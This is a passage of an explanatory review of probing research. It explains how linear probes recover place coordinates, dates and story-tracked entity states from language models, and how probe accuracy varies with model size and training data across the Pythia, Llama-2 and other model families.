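# Model size and how accurately probes recover space, time and entity state from language models

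## How a probe measures a representation, and how model families vary in size

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be the tense of a verb, the latitude of a city, or the box in which a story has put an apple. Researchers fit the probe on examples whose answers they know, leave the language model unchanged, and score the probe on examples they held back. If the probe does well, the language model's numbers encode the property in a form that a simple formula can extract. Probes tend to do better on larger models. The reason is hard to establish because large models differ from small ones in several ways, some of which could help a probe even if the larger model represented the property no better.

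Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector, partly using information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream. The number of components in a hidden state is the model's width, written d.

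Probing is older than the transformer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that worked on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The general scheme is still the same. A model turns an input x into a representation f(x), and a separate function g, the probe, predicts the property being studied from f(x). The probe's score depends on the model, the probe and the examples used to fit the probe, so it does not measure the model alone.

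### From a name to a prediction

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 towns, natural features and buildings from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and excluded places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years.

One of the names is "Caspian Sea". In the simplest version of the experiment, the model receives only a start-of-text marker and that name. Gurnee and Tegmark save the hidden state of the name's last token after every layer. A hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole name. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in Meta's Llama-2 family, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the name yields 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

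Repeating this for n places gives, for each layer, a matrix A with n rows and d columns. A second matrix, Y, holds the true coordinates, with latitude in one column and longitude in the other. The probe is a matrix W of d rows and two columns, and fitting it means finding weights that bring AW close to Y. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which picks the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

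The first term is the sum of squared errors over the training places. The second is the sum of squared weights multiplied by λ, a number that sets how much large weights cost. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution in one step:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, I is the d-by-d identity matrix, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. A hidden state has thousands of components, many of them nearly redundant, so without the penalty the regression can fit chance patterns in the training sample using huge weights that cancel one another. If there are fewer training places than components, AᵀA has no inverse, but AᵀA + λI does for any positive λ.

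Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training places. For each candidate value, they predict every place from a probe fitted to all the others, and they keep the value with the smallest error. With ridge regression, this takes one fit per candidate instead of tens of thousands of fits, because the error on a left-out place i equals its error when the probe is fitted to all the places, divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ, where H = A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ.

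Suppose the Caspian Sea is in the test set. Multiplying its hidden state, a row of 4,096 numbers, by W gives two numbers, which should be close to its latitude and longitude, 42° north and 51° east. Each is just a weighted sum of the hidden state's components (plus, in practice, a constant). Predicting the year a historical figure died works the same way, except that Y has a single column.

Each layer of each model needs its own probe, so Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, needs 80 probes for the world map alone. Researchers often use relative depth to compare models with different numbers of layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 50%.

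### The scores

The usual score for a numerical property is R², the share of the variance in the test data that the predictions explain. For true values y, predictions ŷ and a mean true value ȳ,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Suppose a probe predicts latitudes of 20, 30 and 40 for three test places whose true latitudes are 10, 30 and 50. Its squared errors sum to 200. Guessing the mean latitude, 30, for all three would give squared errors that sum to 800, so R² is 1 − 200/800, or 0.75. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does only as well as guessing the mean. On held-out data it can also be negative. For example, predictions of 50, 30 and 10 for the same places give an R² of −3.

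Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of the predictions with the rank order of the true values, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example above it is 1, because the probe puts the three places in the right order even though it squeezes them towards the middle. A high Spearman correlation with a lower R² often means that the predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale.

Neither figure accounts for how crowded a region is. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 km matters far more for a city on the American East Coast than for one in Siberia, so they add their own measure, proximity error. For each place, it is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position does. Lower values are better, and random predictions give 0.5.

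Probes for yes-or-no properties use a classifier instead of a regression. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fit one of their probes as a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, with the same kind of penalty on squared weights as in ridge regression. They score it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives receive 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe error, which is 0.25 in this example and 0.5 for random guessing.

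### Readable and used

A high score on held-out places shows that location is linearly readable from the hidden states. This means that a fixed weighted sum of their components tracks latitude, even for places not used to fit the probe. Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so a raw score is weak evidence of what the model has learned unless it is compared with a baseline.

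Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised one such comparison. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so much less of its score on the real task can be attributed to ELMo's representations. The result favours linear probes, although they also memorised many of the random labels.

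Geographic probes are somewhat better protected, because the test names are new to the probe and it could not predict coordinates assigned to them at random. But Gurnee and Tegmark warn that several thousand weights per coordinate leave room for "substantial memorization" of the training set, and a wider model gives the probe more weights.

A probe can also recover information that the model does not use. Researchers train the probe after the language model, and, as Belinkov stresses, the probe's training does not depend on what the model does with its hidden states. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe (a small neural network) still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared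 with 82.9% when the network was trained on an equally large set of mixed-tense sentences and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting the same type of network from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

To show that a model uses a representation, one has to change something inside the model and watch the output, because even a high R² is not good evidence of use. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on a small scale. In Llama-2-7B they found a single neuron whose activation correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with a sentence that names a famous work and stops partway through its release year. When they held the neuron at different values, the most likely decade changed. This is good evidence of use, but only for one neuron in one model.

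Low scores also need care, because they show only that a property is not linearly readable at the token and layer the researcher chose. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the consensus that such scores are weak evidence that the property is absent.

### Model families

If a probe scores better on one company's large model than on another's small one, the cause could be size, training data, or design. Researchers therefore compare models from the same family, which share training data and design and differ mainly in size.

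*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of models built for this kind of work. All eight sizes were trained on the same English text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and the designers kept their choices uniform even where they expected this to hurt the smaller models' performance. The Llama-2 family is less tightly controlled. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that every size was trained on 2 trillion tokens from one mix of public data, but the 70B model had a more efficient form of attention (the step that draws on earlier tokens) and half the learning rate of the 7B and 13B models. Llama-2 still allows a cleaner comparison than the first LLaMA family, described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). In that family, the two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion,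 so more parameters also meant more data.

Llama-2 kept most of the first Llama family's architecture. The Llama-2 layer counts and widths below come from *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and they match those of the first family's models with 6.7, 13.0 and 65.2 billion parameters. The Pythia figures are from Biderman and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width (d) | Training tokens |
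|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 300 billion |
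| Pythia-12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 300 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | – | 32 | 4,096 | 2 trillion |
| Llama-2-13B | – | 40 | 5,120 | 2 trillion |
| Llama-2-70B | – | 80 | 8,192 | 2 trillion |

Pythia model names give total parameters, including the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving the embeddings out, which reduces Pythia-70M to under 19 million parameters. It also raises the size ratio between the largest and smallest models in the suite from about 170 to about 600. The slope of any curve of probe score against size therefore depends on which count its author used.

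Parameter count, number of layers and width mostly increase together. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the number of layers grows sixfold and the width tenfold, so a ridge probe on the largest model has ten times as many weights as one on the smallest. A plot of R² against parameter count is therefore also, in effect, a plot against width.

In the table, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, 2,048, but 16 and 24 layers respectively, so width cannot explain a difference between their probe scores. Pythia-1B also has fewer layers than Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same depth but different widths, as do Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same depth and width, but Llama-2-7B was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. They come from different makers, with different data and designs, so comparing them can suggest an effect of training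 data but cannot establish one.

### Facts in the weights and states in the text

The words "Caspian Sea" don't contain a latitude, so if a probe finds one in the hidden state, it must have come from the model's weights, which acquired it from the training text. Earlier studies of factual recall, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that the weights add this kind of information mainly in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the name.

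Other properties exist only in the text the model is reading. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about boxes. One story starts with the apple in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the clock and the jar in Box 2, and one object in each of four other boxes. Then a watch is put into Box 1, the jar is taken out of Box 2, and the apple is moved from Box 0 to Box 1. The text stops at "Box 1 contains the", and the correct answers are the peach, the watch and the apple. A fact like this, which can change as the story continues, is called an entity state. A binding is the model's internal link between an entity and the attribute the text gives it, here between an object and its box.

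Tang and colleagues train a linear classifier for each of 100 possible objects on the hidden state of the final "the", to predict which of the seven boxes holds the object or whether it is absent. A second set of classifiers predicts only whether each object is in the box that the last sentence names. Plain accuracy would be misleadingly high for both sets, because a box never holds more than three of the 100 objects and "absent" is nearly always correct, so Tang and colleagues also report accuracy on just the objects that the story mentions.

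A good probe score has more possible explanations when the probe recovers a fact than when it recovers a state. A static embedding of "Caspian Sea" could reflect words that often appear near the name, such as Baku, Iran and sturgeon, and this alone might let a probe place it in roughly the right part of the map. The static embedding of "apple" is the same in every story, so it holds no information about where the apple is as long as the stories assign objects to boxes at random. A probe that finds the right box must therefore be using information the model computed from the text.

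## Space and time: what probes recover as models grow

Early attempts to find geography in transformers found rather little. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into three plain sentences each, such as "She moved to X". They ran the sentences through GPT-2 and through two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a sentence in both directions and learn by filling in masked words. GPT-2, like Pythia and Llama-2, is a decoder, which works from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. Liétard and colleagues averaged each name's hidden states over the last four layers and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude on 80% of the cities.

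For the remaining cities, predictions from the smaller BERT were off by 3,780 km on average, and those from BERT-Large by 3,077 km. RoBERTa's error also fell with size, from 4,148 to 3,686 km. GPT-2 did worst, at 4,498 km. Probes fitted to coordinates shuffled among the cities had an error of about 7,000 km, so the real probes did recover some geographic information, though their precision was closer to the level of a continent than a country. Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, gave an error of 3,447 km, better than every transformer except BERT-Large. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec did better than all the transformers. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode "limited" geographic information, though larger ones encode more.

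The comparison with Word2Vec was uneven. By their account, its vectors came from 150 billion words of news, while BERT's training text had about 3.3 billion words. The transformers were also small by later standards: by Gurnee and Tegmark's count, the largest had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as Llama-2-70B.

### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark used much larger models and many more names. Besides the world places from DBpedia, they assembled five other datasets.

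| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Towns, natural features, structures |
| USA | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural features, structures |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Schools, places of worship, transport facilities, public housing |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 |
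| Entertainment | 31,321 | Release date | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 |

A probe can score well on lists like these by accident. LaGuardia airport, for example, consists of many buildings with separate entries, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all the buildings of such a complex on the same side of the split, and did the same with all the works of one author, artist or director. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, so they rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's name. The model can still use the word "Iowa", though, because it comes earlier in the string. The world list also comes entirely from English Wikipedia, which biases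 it towards English-speaking countries.

They fitted a ridge probe at every layer of the three Llama-2 models and of six Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B parameters. Larger models gave more accurate probes in both families. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Llama-2 figures below are from 60% depth, on the plateau. The last column gives the fraction by which unexplained variance (1 − R²) falls from the 7B model to the 70B model.

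| Dataset | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Gain, 7B to 70B | Unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.030 | 25% |
| USA | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.065 | 32% |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.140 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.050 | 23% |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.097 | 46% |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 42% |

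Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made little or no difference to these scores in Llama-2-70B. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them markedly, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

### Which names gain most

In R², the gain from 7B to 70B is six times as large for headlines as for world places, and nearly five times as large for New York. The most likely reason is how often the training text mentions each item. The world list leaves out places that few people look up on Wikipedia, and people usually write about the places they look up. Probes already recover these locations fairly well from the 7B model, and an R² of 0.881 leaves little room for improvement. A public school in Queens, however, may appear in only a few documents. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected New York to score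 worst because most of its entries are obscure, and they noted that the largest model also did best there relative to the others. They suggest that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities.

However, part of this pattern arises because R² cannot exceed 1, so a dataset that starts at 0.88 cannot gain 0.14. When gains are measured by the share of unexplained variance removed, New York drops from second place to last, and entertainment moves to first. Headlines rank high by both measures. It is therefore fair to say that obscure items gain most in R², but the 70B model still leaves nearly two-thirds of the variance in New York locations unexplained.

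For world places, the benefit of size is so small that it disappears under a different measure. Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error on ordinary test places, averaged so that every country counts equally, was 0.071, 0.068 and 0.071 for the three model sizes. For New York, the error averaged in the same way over boroughs was 0.331, 0.319 and 0.262.

Unlike the other items, a headline doesn't name something whose date the model might have stored. To date the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", for example, a model has to connect social distancing with the pandemic and combine this information at the last token. Scores improved notably when a full stop was added to the headline and probed instead of the last word, which suggests that some of the relevant information had not reached that word. The steep rise in headline scores as models grow may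 therefore reflect better sentence comprehension as much as better memory for dates.

The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Going from 7B to 13B is slightly less than one doubling, and going from 13B to 70B is almost two and a half. Per doubling, the gain for headlines falls from about 0.09 to 0.04, while the gain for New York rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The gain per doubling also falls for world places, US places and historical figures, and rises for entertainment. Three points are too few to fit a curve, but the datasets clearly do not improve at a common rate.

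### What the spelling gives away

Names carry clues to where and when. Many Spanish place names start with the same few words, a rewritten US county includes its state, and the name of a New York school may include its borough. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go without any language model. For each name, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters and trained regressions on those counts, using the same training and test names as Gurnee and Tegmark. The resulting R² is a floor: a probe has to exceed it before its score is evidence of anything beyond spelling. Garg then worked out what share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score each published probe covers:

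share = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Dataset | Floor (R² from spelling) | Share, Llama-2-7B | Share, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The character-count baselines are surprisingly high. For world places, the baseline reaches an R² of 0.61, compared with the published probe score of 0.881. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar R² for static word vectors on the same dataset, between 0.50 and 0.59. The probes still beat the baseline comfortably on every dataset except New York. On every dataset, the 70B model also closes more of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score than the 7B model does, and for headlines the share more than doubles. Spelling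 alone therefore cannot explain the larger model's advantage.

For New York, by contrast, the 70B model's score lies inside the 95% confidence interval for the floor, 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B model's lies below it. A probe on a model's hidden states can do worse than a regression on the spelling of the input because the regression has a separate column for each fragment of spelling, whereas the hidden state of the last token need not keep those fragments in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Garg points out that the larger model may therefore score better because it has more of a map of the city, or simply because its last token retains more of the borough names and numbers in the string. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and this weakens what would otherwise be the most striking size effect among the places.

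The shares are approximate. Garg set the best attainable R² to 1 because nobody can measure the true ceiling, and a better method of predicting from spelling would raise the floors. Garg also refitted one of the original probes, for Llama-2-7B on New York, and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can detect only information that the hidden states encode linearly. If small models encoded a place's location nonlinearly and large models encoded it linearly, a linear probe would score better on the large models even if both held the same information. Comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one is a way to check this.

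Gurnee and Tegmark also trained a neural network probe with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on the same hidden states. On Llama-2-70B, its first layer has about two million weights, against 16,384 for a linear probe of latitude and longitude. The extra capacity helped very little. Over six datasets and three model sizes, the network scored higher than the linear probe in nine of 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.02. It scored lower in the other nine, by as much as 0.097 for headlines on the 7B model, probably because it overfitted. Its scores also rise with model size on every dataset, from 0.897 to 0.926 for world places and from 0.467 to 0.739 for headlines. A more linear encoding of the same information is therefore not a good explanation of the rise between 7B and 70B, at least for the datasets where the network fitted properly.

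Nonlinear probes may have more of an advantage in smaller models. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) probed the encoder DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the decoder GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) for the coordinates of cities. Nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. The paper notes that this disagrees with Gurnee and Tegmark, but the two experiments differ in several ways besides model size. Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, while Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the name. Chen and colleagues also scored these probes by distance over the surface of the globe, where 180° east and 180° west are the same line. A nonlinear probe can learn to join them, but a linear probe cannot. It is therefore unclear whether linear probes understate what models of around a billion parameters contain.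 If they do, some of the rise between 1B and 7B comes from a change in how the models encode the information rather than in how much they encode.

Larger Llama-2 models also gave lower errors when probes predicted positions in the human body instead of on the globe. In *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024) predicted the three-dimensional positions of 117 anatomical landmarks from their names. With a linear probe, the average error on a normalised scale was 8.3 for the 7B model, 7.9 for 13B and 6.9 for 70B. With a neural network, it was 8.2, 8.0 and 7.3. Using the position of the landmark with the most similar name gave an error of 20.7. The differences between model sizes could well be chance, because the test set had only about 35 landmarks and the errors had a standard deviation of around 6.

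A probe can also allow for curvature by transforming the target while staying linear in the hidden state. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) introduces a probe that searches for smooth functions of a date or position that a weighted sum of the hidden state predicts well. It recovers such functions in Llama-2-7B from the entertainment and US datasets. The experiment covers only one model size, so it doesn't show how recovery changes as models grow, but it suggests that quantities other than raw latitude and calendar year are worth predicting.

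### More families, and smaller models

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the comparison to models smaller than the smallest Llama-2. They reused the world dataset (39,504 names in their copy) and its train-test split, put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?", and fitted a ridge probe on the last token of the name. They tested decoders from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2 families, and encoders including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. For each model they used the best layer, which was usually the last.

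Scores rose with size in all these families, and even tiny models gave maps with recognisable continents. Model size therefore accounts for much of the difference between the "limited" geography that Liétard and colleagues found in 2021 and the detailed maps from Llama-2. Scores keep rising for at least two orders of magnitude beyond the model sizes they tested. Their smaller probe training set and largely untuned regression probably exaggerated the contrast. Godey and colleagues checked whether longer vectors alone could produce the rise by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself, but this did not improve the scores.

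Encoders and decoders of the same size mostly scored alike, except for BERT. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B, which has three times as many parameters and hidden states twice as wide. Godey and colleagues call this unexpected and do not explain it. One possible reason is that about three-quarters of BERT's 3.3 billion words of training text came from English Wikipedia, the source of the place list, while Pythia's training text was far larger and far more varied. BERT's ability to use the words after a place name probably doesn't explain the result, because it should help the other encoders just as much.

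Multilingual models did worse than their size would predict. The encoder XLM-R scored below comparable encoders, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia. A multilingual model has to divide its parameters among its languages, and the list uses English names. These disadvantages seem to outweigh any benefit from training on text in many languages, which presumably mentions a wider range of places.

Later work also found the map in newer models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used ridge probes to recover a linear map of city coordinates from all 17 models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama-3, Phi, Mistral and Gemma-2 families and had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the finding is general, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the set mixes base and instruction-tuned models and Wu et al.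 ran the largest at reduced numerical precision. They also studied how strongly one can steer a model towards a concept by adding a vector to its hidden states. With a fixed vector strength and layer, this appeared to increase with size across the Qwen3 models. No significant trend remained once they scaled the vector to the length of each model's hidden states and chose the layer on separate data. The probing result does not depend on that procedure, but the steering result shows how easily a measurement choice can produce a trend with size.

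*GPSBench* (2026) reports how often models match coordinates to the right place when asked directly. Between Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 86.5% for countries, from 35.2% to 52.5% for provinces, and from 0.8% to 2.8% for cities. Cities had the largest relative gain, but accuracy there remains very low. A probe might still do well on the same models, because getting a latitude from a place name is a different task from getting a place name from a string of digits.

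### Uneven errors

Probe accuracy differs widely between regions, which a worldwide average hides. Godey and colleagues found that as Pythia models get larger, the squared error of the probe's predicted coordinates falls on every continent, but the gaps between continents do not narrow significantly. A map of the errors for Pythia-1B shows large errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and the smallest errors at the latitudes of Europe and North America.

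The comparison between countries used the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of income inequality. It adds up the absolute differences in error between every pair of countries and scales the total by the overall level of error. It is zero if all countries have the same error and higher if a few of them account for most of it. The coefficient rose with model size, so although larger models are more accurate, their remaining errors are more concentrated in a few countries.

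The Gini coefficient can rise even when the error falls for every country. Suppose a small model has an error of 100 for one country and 400 for another, and a large model has errors of 40 and 280. Both errors fall, and the absolute gap between them shrinks from 300 to 240. But the second country's error goes from four times the first's to seven times, so the Gini coefficient rises. Godey and colleagues conclude that scaling can amplify geographical bias, which is true if one measures bias in relative terms. This conclusion also fits the flat proximity errors for world places in Llama-2, which weight every country equally. If the improvement goes mainly to countries with many entries on the list, a pooled R² will rise while an average over countries hardly moves.

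The training text accounts for some of this unevenness. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Godey and colleagues counted country names in an extract of 3.5 million of its documents and found 15 million matches. The probe's error tends to be smaller for places in countries that the text names more often, though the correlation is mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. The population of the place made no difference to the error.

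Godey and colleagues used country names because place names are ambiguous. For example, a search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, would also turn up every use of the English adverb. But country names are a crude measure of how much a model has been able to learn about a particular town, so a mild correlation across countries is compatible with a strong one across places.

### Parameters or training text

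If frequency in the training text matters, so does the amount of training text, which varies a good deal between model families. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same depth and width, so model size cannot explain a difference between their probe scores. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the gap between the Llama and Pythia models as "especially striking" and suspect that the amount of training text is the cause. They used only Llama-2 for the rest of their experiments.

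Plotting all nine models on one chart, from Pythia-160M to Llama-2-70B, would show a steep rise in probe accuracy with parameter count. Part of that rise would come from the jump in training data between the 6.9B and 7B models, from Pythia's 300 billion tokens to Llama-2's 2 trillion. Only the slope within each family can isolate size. Pythia is the better family for this because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. The rise that Godey and colleagues found within Pythia is therefore the clearest sign that larger models give better maps even when the text does not change. However, the larger models are also deeper and wider. As Wu and colleagues note about Qwen3, the sizes in a family are also separate training runs, so any other differences between the runs will affect the slope.

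Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, directly examined the role of frequency. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country and its largest city, grouped into 25 types of relation. For OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose makers published the training data in its original order, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared together up to each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they counted over all of its training text.

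They tested linearity by approximating the model's own computation, from the subject's hidden state in a middle layer to the final hidden state that produces the object, with a single linear map plus a constant. They derived this approximation from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples, whereas a ridge probe fits weights to labels. They then used the map to edit a subject's hidden state, for instance to make the model name the guitar rather than the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. Their score, which they call causality, is the share of edits that succeed. A high score shows that the model uses the linear form, which a probe's R² does not show.

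In the OLMo models, a relation's score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects had occurred together. It did not matter when in training those occurrences came. Relations with frequent enough pairs had a good linear map even after 41 billion tokens of training, while relations with rare pairs often had none after 2 trillion. The names of stars and their constellations, which occurred together only about 21 times on average, scored 44% in the final OLMo-7B. Given five examples, the model could still name the right constellation 84% of the time, so a fact can be available to a model without being in linear form.

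Merullo and colleagues also found that the score passed 90% at about 1,000 joint occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds help explain the gap between Pythia and Llama-2. A fact that turns up once in every billion tokens would appear 300 times in Pythia's training data and about 2,000 times in Llama-2's. The thresholds for models of 6 or 7 billion parameters lie between those two numbers, so the fact would probably take linear form in Llama-2-7B but not in Pythia-6.9B. This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that both training sets mention the fact at the same rate, and because Merullo and colleagues studied discrete answers, whereas coordinates are continuous.

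The thresholds also suggest why size helps most with obscure names. If a model of 7 billion parameters needs a quarter as many mentions as one of 1 billion, the larger model gains the facts whose mention counts fall between the two thresholds, but it gains little for Los Angeles, which was above both. Merullo and colleagues warn that they cannot draw conclusions about size from three models. But if the relation holds, parameters and training text are partly interchangeable, and a small model trained on a lot of text could give a better map than a larger one trained on less.

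## Entity state: what probes recover from a text as models grow

Unlike a town's location, the contents of a box depend on the story. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a story in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of Box R and Box S, and the model must name the contents of Box R. The answer is the sock, although no sentence mentions both the sock and Box R.

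The model needs only the bindings between objects and boxes before the swap, but afterward it also has to apply a change. Most of the evidence on model size concerns bindings alone. Geographic scores rise gradually with size, while the binding results look more like a threshold. Small models score near chance on bindings, and models with a billion parameters or more score well and about equally.

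### The first probes for entity state

The first probe evidence came from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They further trained BART and T5, two encoder-decoder models, on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers, then give human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the coloured liquids. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of a computer-generated game in which a player opens containers and picks things up.

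Their probe classifies one proposition at a time, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", as true, false or unknown. Its inputs are two averages of the encoder's hidden states, one over the words that introduce the first beaker and one over the words of the proposition. An entity counts as correct only if the probe classifies every proposition about it correctly.

In Alchemy, the probe was correct for 75.0% of entities with BART and 75.5% with T5, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing ever changes. In TextWorld, the scores were 95.2% and 96.9%, compared with 74.1% for the same assumption. The probes therefore recover some changes of state, but the Alchemy margin is only about 12 points, and the probe got all the beakers right at once in just 7.6% of cases with BART and 14.3% with T5. Most of the information came from pretraining on ordinary text. In Alchemy, models without pretraining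 scored 64.9% at best, while pretrained models without the further training scored 69.3% and 74.1%. Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states, which changed the generated text in predictable ways. They report a single score for each type of model, so their results don't measure the effect of model size.

### How a tag joins an entity to its attribute

Comparing model sizes is easier if we know how a model represents the binding between an entity and its attributes. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", the model must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

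They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag. Alice and France share one tag, Bob and Thailand share another, and the tags would be the same if the names and countries were different. Each tag is a pair of vectors, which the model adds to the hidden states of the entity and the attribute:

hidden state of the k-th entity e = f(e) + b(k)

hidden state of the k-th attribute a = g(a) + c(k)

f(e) and g(a) depend on the words, while the binding vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on which pair the words belong to. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose binding vector matches Bob's.

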